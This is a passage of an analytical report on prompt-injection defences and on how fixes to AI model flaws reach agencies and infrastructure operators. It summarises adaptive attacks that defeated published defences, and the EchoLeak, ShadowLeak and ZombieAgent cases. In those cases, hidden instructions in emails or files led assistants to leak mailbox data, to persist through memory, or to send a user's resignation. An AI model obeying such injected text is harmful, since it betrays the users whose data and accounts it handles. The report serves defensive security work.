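David C also compares prompt injection to SQL injection. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few developers had protected them. Defaults improved after a decade of breaches, and he fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications. He also says SQL injection is now rare in websites, which is hard to reconcile with its place on the 2023 lists of the most stubborn software weaknesses. If he is too optimistic about that, his warning about prompt injection becomes stronger, because even a flaw with a complete remedy has lasted longer than he thinks.

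### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and 13 co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had generally tested against a fixed list of known attacks or with automated methods not designed for the specific defence.

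Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead. Their programs generated a malicious text, submitted it to the defended system, and revised it based on the response. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences for $20,000 in prizes.

Seven of the defences against prompt injection could be added to any model, and the team tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles things like email, workplace chat and travel. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task at least once in up to 800 attempts. The results for two of the models were as follows:

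| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
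| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent takes the same actions, MELON raises an alarm, because something in the material the agent read must have prompted them.

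The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

Filters can also interfere with ordinary work. PIGuard resisted attacks on Gemini better than the other filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. An operator would probably have to make PIGuard less strict before staff would accept it, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would then keep its small advantage. PromptGuard hardly affected ordinary work but did little to stop attacks.

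Defences that train the model itself did no better. StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closest to imitating a parameterised query. It gives the prompt a separate portion for data and trains the model to resist instructions placed there. The adaptive attack succeeded in every case the team tried. David C's argument would lead us to expect this failure, because StruQ's model has to learn the boundary between instructions and data, whereas a database engine enforces it. MetaSecAlign, another trained defence, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the team raised it to 96%.

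The two defences against jailbreaks did just as badly. Circuit Breakers, which relies on training, failed against 100% of the adaptive attacks, and RPO, which adds an optimised passage to the prompt, failed against 98%.

The human attackers were more effective than the team's search program. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the program had a single run.

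These are strong results, but some of the conclusions go slightly further than the figures support. Nasr and colleagues say that the prompt-based defences add no robustness, yet Spotlighting reduced successful attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger attack budget would overcome that model too, which is likely but untested. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The team also excluded designs that restrict an agent's actions, because those restrictions would have blocked its attacks in most scenarios. Several team members had helped invent one such design.

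The test may not closely resemble a real attack, because the program that attacked the filters was allowed 800 attempts and could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. Its successful attacks on Gemini took few attempts, though, with a median of 13 without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker might practise on a private subscription to the same product. If they have to practise on the victim's system, failed attempts leave traces, and David C recommends logging enough of a model's inputs, outputs and actions to notice them.

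At least one defence looks better when measured by single attempts. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions against one version of Gemini succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. But for several other defences, the success rate was higher with the defence than without it, presumably because the participants differed in skill and effort, so these numbers cannot be used to rank the products. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, but they object to treating a filter as a solution.

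### EchoLeak

The best-documented failure of such filters in a commercial product involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak confidential material. Asking Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email was enough to trigger the leak, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked a link.

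*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account of the attack. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limiting which sites the page could load images from. The attack got past all three. As far as Aim could tell, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented it.

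Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and the repair took about five months. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told the magazine that five months was very long for this kind of flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim withheld its findings until Microsoft had finished the repair.

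According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft completed the fix in May, and the public advisory came out on 11 June, when the flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to The Decoder, the company said that no customers had been affected and that it was adding more layers of defence.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a widely used product, but the researchers who found it carried it out themselves, and nobody has reported a criminal using it. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so Microsoft's advisory and fix are better evidence that the flaw was serious than the superlatives in Aim's account.

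Microsoft could patch the link filter and the browser rule because they were ordinary code. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove certain links and embedded images from outside material, and options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These measures block ways for data to leak and reduce what an attacker can get the model to read. They do not enable the model to distinguish a stranger's email from its user's request. Copilot will also sometimes miss information the user needs if it ignores outside messages.

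Some measures that Reddy and Gujral recommend, such as tags around outside text and better input filters, resemble defences that Nasr and colleagues overcame a month later. Reddy and Gujral also recommend stricter limits on what Copilot may retrieve, and these limits do not depend on the model's judgement.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Deep Research mode that reads sources and writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how an email with hidden instructions made the agent send an employee's name and address from the mailbox to an outside server. The final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the customer's own network monitoring could not have detected it.

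Radware, a security company, reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

Twenty-three days later Radware submitted another report. By then OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could use web addresses, because earlier attacks had used them to carry data out. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way to get data out without breaking the new rule. The researchers also made the attack persist after a user shared a malicious file once, because ChatGPT stored the attacker's instructions in its memory and followed them in later conversations. In another version, the agent collected email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to them.

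Bugcrowd, the service through which Radware reported the flaw, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware (2026) announced the discovery on 8 January. Radware was developing a product to protect AI agents, so it had a commercial interest in describing the threat vividly. But Bugcrowd's test and OpenAI's repair support Radware's central claim that the earlier restriction was not enough. The reports describe researchers' demonstrations, not attacks on real victims.

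A patch for ordinary software may also fix only the reported example and leave a closely related flaw open. An engineer can then look for the common cause and correct it. Here the common cause was that the model followed instructions in an email, and OpenAI's restriction limited only what the model could do afterwards. Such a restriction can still be effective if it covers every way for data to leave, but this one did not cover them all.

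### OpenAI's view of the problem

Six days after it fixed the ZombieAgent flaw, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a statement about its web browser with a built-in agent. The statement acknowledges that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees hard to offer. OpenAI expects to keep strengthening its defences for years and hopes to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive.

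This admission is close to the NCSC's position two weeks earlier, and it carries some weight because OpenAI has an interest in selling agents. OpenAI and the NCSC differ more in what they advise. David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. OpenAI presents Atlas as one of its most general-purpose products and asks users to limit the risk themselves by keeping the agent logged out of websites where possible, checking its requests for confirmation carefully, and giving it narrow tasks.

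The Decoder objected that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise fraud but only OpenAI can change how its agent behaves. That criticism is fair and fits the secure-by-design principle that makers should carry the burden of security, but OpenAI's advice is still sensible. An agent that is not logged in to a bank account cannot send money from it, even if an attacker deceives the model. A maker following the secure-by-design principle would make the restricted mode the default. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that outside experts regarded the risk as "a feature not a bug", and asked whether agents could ever operate safely across the open web.

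### The case for fast repair

A maker that cannot remove a flaw may still be able to stay ahead of the people exploiting it. This is easier with hosted models, because the maker can apply a fix without waiting for each operator to install it. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak in Copilot reached every customer at once. However, customers can't check the fix for themselves. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the public record, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected but has a dash in place of a version number, so a security team has nothing to compare with its own installation.

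OpenAI has tried to find flaws faster as well as fix them faster. It trained a language model to attack its browser agent by rewarding successful attacks. Before settling on an attack, the model can test it on a simulated copy of the agent, study the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack to improve it. This gives OpenAI's model an advantage over outside attackers, who do not see the agent's reasoning.

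In one demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a malicious email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says its automated attacker has also found strategies that did not appear in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and adjusts the surrounding safeguards. It has already sent one such update to all Atlas users. There is some reason to expect this to work better than StruQ or MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues note that, in earlier work on image classifiers, training produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI similarly keeps training new versions of the agent against its best current attacker. However, the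 company gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it achieved.

Fixes have also been slower in practice than they could be in principle. The three flaws that outside researchers reported took roughly five months, seven weeks and twelve weeks to fix. OpenAI's loop is meant to find flaws before anyone reports them, so a fair test would be how often outsiders still find one first.

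Defenders can also update filters quickly. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each type of jailbreak, generated many variations on it, and trained an input filter on the results. The filter reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by more than 15. The attacks came from a prepared collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

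Anthropic has produced stronger evidence for filters with a narrow purpose. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes input and output filters trained on artificial examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, the filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past the filters at all eight levels.

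The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a lightweight check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more computing. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and uses one-fortieth as much computing as a single filter that reads every exchange in full. The company tested it with more than 1,700 hours of red teaming.

Anthropic's results show that a well-designed filter can make attacks much harder without badly degrading the product. But these filters mainly block requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, a subject that rarely comes up in ordinary use. Prompt injection can involve any subject. An instruction to forward a file is legitimate if it comes from the user but malicious if it comes from a stranger's email, and a filter that checks only the wording can't easily tell which it is.

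## Delivering fixes to agencies and infrastructure operators

A repaired model or a better filter protects an agency only once the agency's systems run it. Every step of the patch cycle, from the first report to the final check, is harder for a model than for ordinary software. In 2026, operators also have many more ordinary software patches to install.

### Reporting a flaw in a model

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors and found that 96 of them (36%) gave outsiders no way to report a flaw. Only 48 of the 264 mentioned flaws specific to AI. Policies that addressed such flaws accepted reports of model extraction 90% of the time, adversarial examples 80% and prompt injection 71%, but jailbreaks only 27%.

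Vendors have some reason to exclude jailbreaks from schemes that pay for each valid report, because jailbreaks are easy to produce and hard to fix. But an agency that finds a jailbreak in its public advice service still needs to tell somebody who can act on it. The survey counts companies, so in these percentages a start-up counts as much as a vendor that supplies half of a government's agencies.

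Reports about models also need a different kind of evidence, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). A single input that causes a crash shows that an ordinary program has a bug, but every model makes some mistakes, so the finder has to show statistically that a model's failure is more than chance. The paper uses the broader word "flaw" because many problems with models, such as bias, involve no attacker and may not meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability.

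Public lists of AI flaws are short. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Vulnerability Database had 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and did not cover problems that arise in deployment. By comparison, the CVE list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025 alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). An agency that finds no entry for its model can therefore conclude almost nothing about whether the model is sound.

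Finders sometimes keep a flaw secret because no patch is possible. Lohn and Hoffman think this makes little sense for models, because customers can often protect themselves. The owner of a phone with unreliable face recognition, for instance, can turn the feature off or keep sensitive data elsewhere. They expect responsibility to shift in this way from vendors to users, which means more work for operators. Security teams mostly have to choose which ordinary patches to install first, but with a flawed model they may have to decide how much accuracy to give up for security. Lohn and Hoffman warn that some operators will need larger teams. Warning customers also alerts attackers, so the case for a warning is strongest when customers can act immediately.

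### Whether a model flaw gets a CVE number

Security software uses CVE numbers to search an operator's machines for known flaws. The numbers also help determine how quickly a US federal agency has to act.

The rules for assigning CVE numbers do not exclude AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid the organisations that assign numbers from basing a decision solely on the type of technology. These organisations should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and even if they cannot reach a clear decision. They may also assign one to a product that somebody has altered to contain a backdoor.

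Another rule makes many model flaws less likely to receive a number. A way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method normally does not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. This is sensible for antivirus software, which nobody expects to catch every virus. If the rule were applied to the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, a newly worded prompt that gets through would probably not receive a number.

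In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chip maker NVIDIA argues that models should almost never receive CVE numbers. It proposes asking whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer is nearly always no. An adversarial example exploits a model that is working as trained, and almost every model is vulnerable to some. NVIDIA would assign the number to the application that let the attacker send such inputs, just as an SQL injection flaw is attributed to the website, not the database. It allows one possible exception, for deliberately poisoned weights, because the defect is in an identifiable file.

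NVIDIA is right that operators could not work out what to install from a vulnerability number that meant only "this classifier can be fooled". The comparison with SQL injection is less convincing, because an application built on a language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has an interest in where people record the fault.

The CVE Program's AI working group likewise told the CVE Board (2025) that most flaws arise in applications rather than in models. It has also drafted a guide to when prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files should receive CVE identifiers.

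The CVE system can work well for a flaw in an application. CVE-2024-3303 is a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a product that programmers use to store and review code. CIRCL's copy of the record lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, with similar ranges for two later series. An operator can check its own installation against those ranges in a minute, but can't do so with the EchoLeak record, which has a dash in place of a version.

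Under the rules, organisations should not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. So if a contractor fine-tunes a model for a single agency and introduces a flaw, that flaw will normally have no public record.

### Customised copies and published weights

Many operators run a model that has changed since their vendor released it. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a network intrusion detector that adjusts to each customer's normal traffic. Two customers who start with the same model may have different ones a few months later, and an attack that works on one model may fail on the other.

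The usual ways of finding affected machines don't work when a faulty model has been fine-tuned. Vendors normally publish a cryptographic hash with a patch, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, so that customers can detect tampering. Changing a single weight changes a model's hash completely, so an operator could use a list of hashes to find exact copies of a faulty model, but not versions fine-tuned from it.

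To find which of its systems may have inherited a flaw from a base model, an operator needs a record of each system's base model, the version used, and any further training. Somebody then has to attack those systems to find out whether they have the flaw. If the vendor repairs the base model, installing the new weights would erase the operator's customisation, so the operator has to fine-tune the repaired model and repeat its tests. An operator that did not keep its fine-tuning data may be unable to do this.

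Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If they later discover a flaw, they can remove the file from their site and release a corrected version, but they cannot recall the copies, which run on other people's machines with no connection to the developer. Users do not have to register, so the developer may not know whom to warn. Other people may also have compressed the model, merged it with another or fine-tuned it, and published the result under a new name.

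Old copies of open-source code cause similar problems, but they are easier to find because a scanner can often recognise a vulnerable function inside a larger program, while model weights contain no such function.

An agency that holds a model's weights can test attacks on its own copy as often as it likes, and the model changes only when the agency changes it. A hosted model gets fixes sooner, but the vendor may also change its behaviour when the agency is not ready.

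### Checking that the fix has worked

A model's version number shows which weights are running, but not whether the attack still works on them. Operators therefore need working attack code as much as vendors do, and Lohn and Hoffman want reports to include it.

One failed attack does not show that a fix works, because many attacks on models succeed only some of the time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds roughly 3/p. An operator that sees no successes in 20 attempts can therefore rule out only success rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 attempts.

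Even if the reported attack fails 300 times after a fix, a variant may still succeed, as ZombieAgent did against OpenAI's restriction on web addresses. Operators should therefore also test variants, and repeat their tests of the system's ordinary work in case the fix has broken something else.

### The 2026 patch wave

Operators have to do this extra work while ordinary patches are arriving faster. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (May 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, warned that skilled people using AI can now exploit technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations prefer short-term gains to resilient products. He expects a rush of updates as makers fix these problems in all types of software.

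According to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, the agency advises organisations to patch faster, more often and at greater scale. It says those that cannot update everything should start with systems exposed to the internet and work inwards. It also recommends automatic updates and, where a supplier offers it, "hot patching", which installs a fix without interrupting the service. The agency acknowledges that patching will not always be enough, because some old systems no longer receive patches and their operators have to bring them back into support or replace them. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* adds that Whitehouse wants vendors to reduce technical debt through memory safety and containment, a secure-by-design argument prompted here by the number of patches.

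By about mid-April, the CVE list of known software vulnerabilities was growing by 174 entries a day, up from 132 in 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Jerry Gamblin, the engineer who made that count, forecast 70,135 entries for the whole year. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by Anthropic, had helped to find, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model.

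The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the subject in July, for which more than 700 people registered. Some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before, including duplicates and polished accounts of flaws that did not exist. Sorting real flaws from false ones had become the main bottleneck, and volunteers who maintain open-source software had little help with it. Participants chose to attend, and the organisers treated their poll as a trial run, so the answers illustrate the strain but are not a reliable measure of it.

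Gamblin told the same forum that talk of an apocalypse was harmful. He argued that the CVE Program gives names to flaws, and that a longer list partly reflects better reporting by more organisations. Other speakers noted that the number of flaws attackers use is growing much more slowly than the number published. AI can also help fix flaws. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from reviewers.

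Project Glasswing provides the best evidence on whether the extra discoveries help attackers. Through the project, Anthropic gave 13 large American organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco, early access to Mythos. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared them with Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the project began, attackers exploited 1.4% of these organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, while the number of exploited flaws did not change.

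So far, the makers in the project have kept up, and the additional flaws have not led to more attacks. But Anthropic chose those makers, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk also had no data on when customers installed the patches, which is the step the NCSC is worried about.

### Deadlines and the speed of attacks

Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, but they sometimes start before the flaw is disclosed. A flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes public is called a zero-day. The fall that Mosk found was mainly in zero-days, which implies that they had made up a good part of the early exploitation. He cites other research in which zero-days stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34 days after someone detected an attack. The average is much higher because some stayed unpatched for a long time.

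Operators take even longer to apply fixes. The email-security company Paubox reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

On 10 June 2026 CISA responded with a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw. Its deadlines depend on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. An agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch, or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk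 Vulnerabilities*. In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already got in.

The order requires agencies to fix a few flaws quickly but lets them delay fixing many others. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, Paubox reports. Agencies have 180 days to comply, until 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its matching rules. CISA cannot impose the deadlines on infrastructure operators, but it has "strongly encouraged" them to take the same steps, AFCEA reported.

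This scheme works poorly for model flaws. CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for each CVE number, so an agency can't look them up for a flaw that has no number. An agency that learns of a serious flaw in its own fine-tuned model has to judge the urgency itself. It can also meet the three-day deadline only if there is a fix to install.

### Why operational technology is slow to change

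Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals. Installing a fix on these systems within three days is seldom realistic. A water company cannot stop its pumps whenever a controller needs a restart, and a power station may have to wait months for the next planned shutdown. After changing a control system, engineers have to show that its protective functions still work, for example that a turbine still shuts down when it spins too fast. The equipment can remain in service for decades, long after its maker has stopped supporting the software or gone out of business.

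CIP-007, a binding North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard for the North American power grid, requires operators of the more important systems to evaluate newly released security patches at least once every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each applicable patch or adopt a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. A patch can therefore wait up to 70 days, or longer under such a plan. That delay would be far too long for an exposed web server under attack, but it is more reasonable for a controller with no internet connection, where a faulty update may be more dangerous than the flaw.

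A machine-learning model makes safety testing harder because retraining can change its response to any input. After retraining, engineers have to test the model again across the whole range of conditions in which the plant operates.

A model in a plant often only gives advice. If a model that predicts bearing wear has a flaw, operators can turn the model off and go back to scheduled inspections while the turbine keeps running. They can rarely do this with a flawed controller. An operator that keeps a model outside the control loop can respond to a flaw within minutes, even if the repair takes months.

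### Preparing for later changes

To make later changes easier, an operator should choose a specific version of a model before putting it into service, rather than run whatever the vendor currently offers under the same name. If results suddenly change, staff can then rule out a change in the model. Staying on one version also delays repairs, so the operator needs someone to watch for new versions and a deadline for deciding on each one.

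An operator needs its own test cases, with correct answers, from its own site, because a vendor's tests may use different cameras, patients or machinery. Before an update, the operator runs the old and new versions on these cases and compares the results case by case, since an unchanged overall score can hide new errors that cancel out the improvements. It can then run the new version in "shadow" for a few weeks, on live data, while staff keep using the old one.

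Rollback means returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. The operator has to keep the old weights, the code that prepares the model's inputs and the matching settings, since a model can fail if any of these do not match. But rolling back a security fix also restores the vulnerability, so the operator needs either another mitigation to turn on at the same time or a manual fallback, with people doing the task without the model. A manual fallback works only if enough staff still know how to do the task, so they have to practise.

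After the update, the operator should watch for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in the quality of the answers. A new camera or a different mix of patients can cause it without any attack. Drift monitoring will usually miss an attack on a single case, because one wrong answer hardly changes a weekly average.

A significant change to a medical device may need fresh approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

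A plan can speed up a security repair only if the manufacturer foresaw that kind of repair. Nobody can describe an undiscovered flaw, but a plan can cover retraining on additional images, which fixes some flaws. A redesigned model, or one with a new medical purpose, would probably need a separate review.

### Updating a fracture detector

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to flag possible fractures in X-rays, and a doctor makes the diagnosis. A researcher discovers that a small mark near the edge of an image often makes version 4 of the model miss a fracture. Many of the training images with that mark came from a clinic where few patients had broken bones, so the model learned to associate the mark with the absence of a fracture. An intruder on the hospital's network could add the mark to any image.

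The vendor warns its customers and supplies 60 images of fractures with the mark added. The hospital runs them through its own copy of the model, which misses 45. That afternoon its engineers add a few lines of code that crop the edges of each image before the model receives it. The doctors also stop relying on the model to decide which patients to see first. The flaw is still there, but it is now much harder to exploit.

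Six weeks later the vendor releases version 5, retrained on images with the mark removed. The vendor's change control plan permits this kind of retraining if the new version finds at least 90% of fractures in a standard test. Version 5 finds 91%, so the vendor does not have to go back to the FDA.

The hospital tests both versions with cropping turned off. Version 5 misses 7 of the 60 marked images and 6 of the same images without the mark, so the mark no longer seems to matter. The engineers then compare the versions on 1,000 old X-rays with known diagnoses, 200 of which show fractures. Version 4 finds 184 of the fractures and version 5 finds 178. Version 5 finds 4 that version 4 missed, but misses 10 that version 4 found.

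That could be bad luck. If the two versions were equally good, 14 disagreements would still split 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. But the engineers notice that 7 of the 10 new misses are wrist fractures. They report this to the vendor and install version 5 after two weeks in shadow mode, provided that a second doctor reads every wrist X-ray until the vendor has an explanation. They keep version 4 in reserve, but nobody may restore it unless cropping is on.

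The hospital takes about 300 of these X-rays a week, and the model normally flags 60. That number typically varies by about 7 by chance, so the engineers set an alarm for any week with fewer than 39 flags or more than 81. One week in the spring, the model flags 88 and the alarm goes off. A technician finds that one X-ray machine has new software that sharpens its images. The hospital sends that machine's images to doctors without the model's flags until the engineers have tested version 5 on them.

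## Deciding whether a task should be given to machine learning

A hospital that uses a model to flag fractures has to test and monitor it for as long as the model is in use. An operator that does a task without machine learning avoids this work and any flaws the model would have had. Whether to use machine learning for a task is therefore the first design decision. The operator usually has to make it, because the vendor does not know the consequences of a wrong answer at a particular site.

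The fullest official advice for operational technology is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Eight other agencies, from the United States and six other countries, co-wrote this voluntary guidance, and companies such as BP and Cisco contributed. Security agencies have also published advice on agents and on prompt injection. None of these documents sets out the decision as a single procedure, but their advice fits into five steps:

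1. State the task and how well the system has to do it.
2. Compare machine learning with simpler tools, including the present method.
3. Name the worst outcome if the model is wrong or an attacker controls its output.
4. Estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all chosen measures are in place.
5. Accept the use, narrow it or refuse it.

### Stating the task

The nine agencies include a fictional assessment by a company whose industrial generator breaks down too often. The company wants a model that detects potential failures 30 days in advance. It will recommend the model only if the system meets thresholds that it sets beforehand:

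- Downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.
- Overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively a machine runs, rises by 10%.
- Data collection takes up no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth.
- False alarms are rare, and each alarm gives staff enough context to act on.

With figures like these, the company can reject a project without arguing about what success means. But the only risk the assessment lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the model misses a failure, which would probably be worse, especially if staff have stopped looking for failures themselves. The agencies warn about this kind of dependence elsewhere in the guidance.

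The other gap is that "rare" has no numerical definition. The agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a company has 100 generators, four of which fail each year, and a model assesses every generator once a month. If the model raises a false alarm in 2% of its assessments of healthy generators, staff get about 24 false alarms a year and at most four real ones. Even at a 2% error rate, six out of seven alarms would be false, and staff might well start to ignore them.

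### Comparing simpler tools

The agencies want operators to ask whether an established tool would meet the need before considering a newer, more complex one. The NSA (2025), one of these agencies, advises operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The generator assessment does not compare the model with a simpler method, such as an alarm that sounds when a bearing's vibration exceeds a fixed limit. Such an alarm would have no training data for an attacker to poison, and its limit would be easy to read and change. If the alarm gave 20 days' warning and the model gave 30, the company would have to decide whether the extra ten days justified the cost of the staff who maintain the model and of the additional hardware and software, which attackers can also target.

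Sometimes the best alternative to machine learning is to stop doing the task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written by six agencies from five countries, advises organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, because this may carry less risk than automating them with agents. An office that wants an agent to chase six signatures for every purchase could first ask whether it needs all six.

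### Where the model would sit

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges its computers in levels from the machinery up to the business offices. The nine agencies use these levels to map where machine learning is or could be useful:

| Level | What is there | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal unusual readings |
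| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting staff |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and office data for signs of attack |

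Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The map includes potential uses as well as established ones, so it doesn't show how common any of them are.

A mistake at level 1 can affect machinery before anyone notices, whereas people usually read a level 5 report before acting on it. But the level is only a rough guide to danger. An agent on the business network that can send commands to the plant may be more dangerous than a small model in a controller.

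The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The reason they give is that these models may be unreliable and can produce plausible falsehoods, so the advice applies even if nobody attacks the system.

It can be hard to separate advice from a safety decision. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a tool for grid control rooms that answers plain-English questions about alarms and helps staff identify the critical ones. EPRI has made it available for testing, which does not show that any control room relies on it. Staff would still make the decisions, but if such a tool ranked an urgent alarm too low, they might act too late. An operator considering one should therefore assess it as part of the safety decision.

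### Naming the worst outcome

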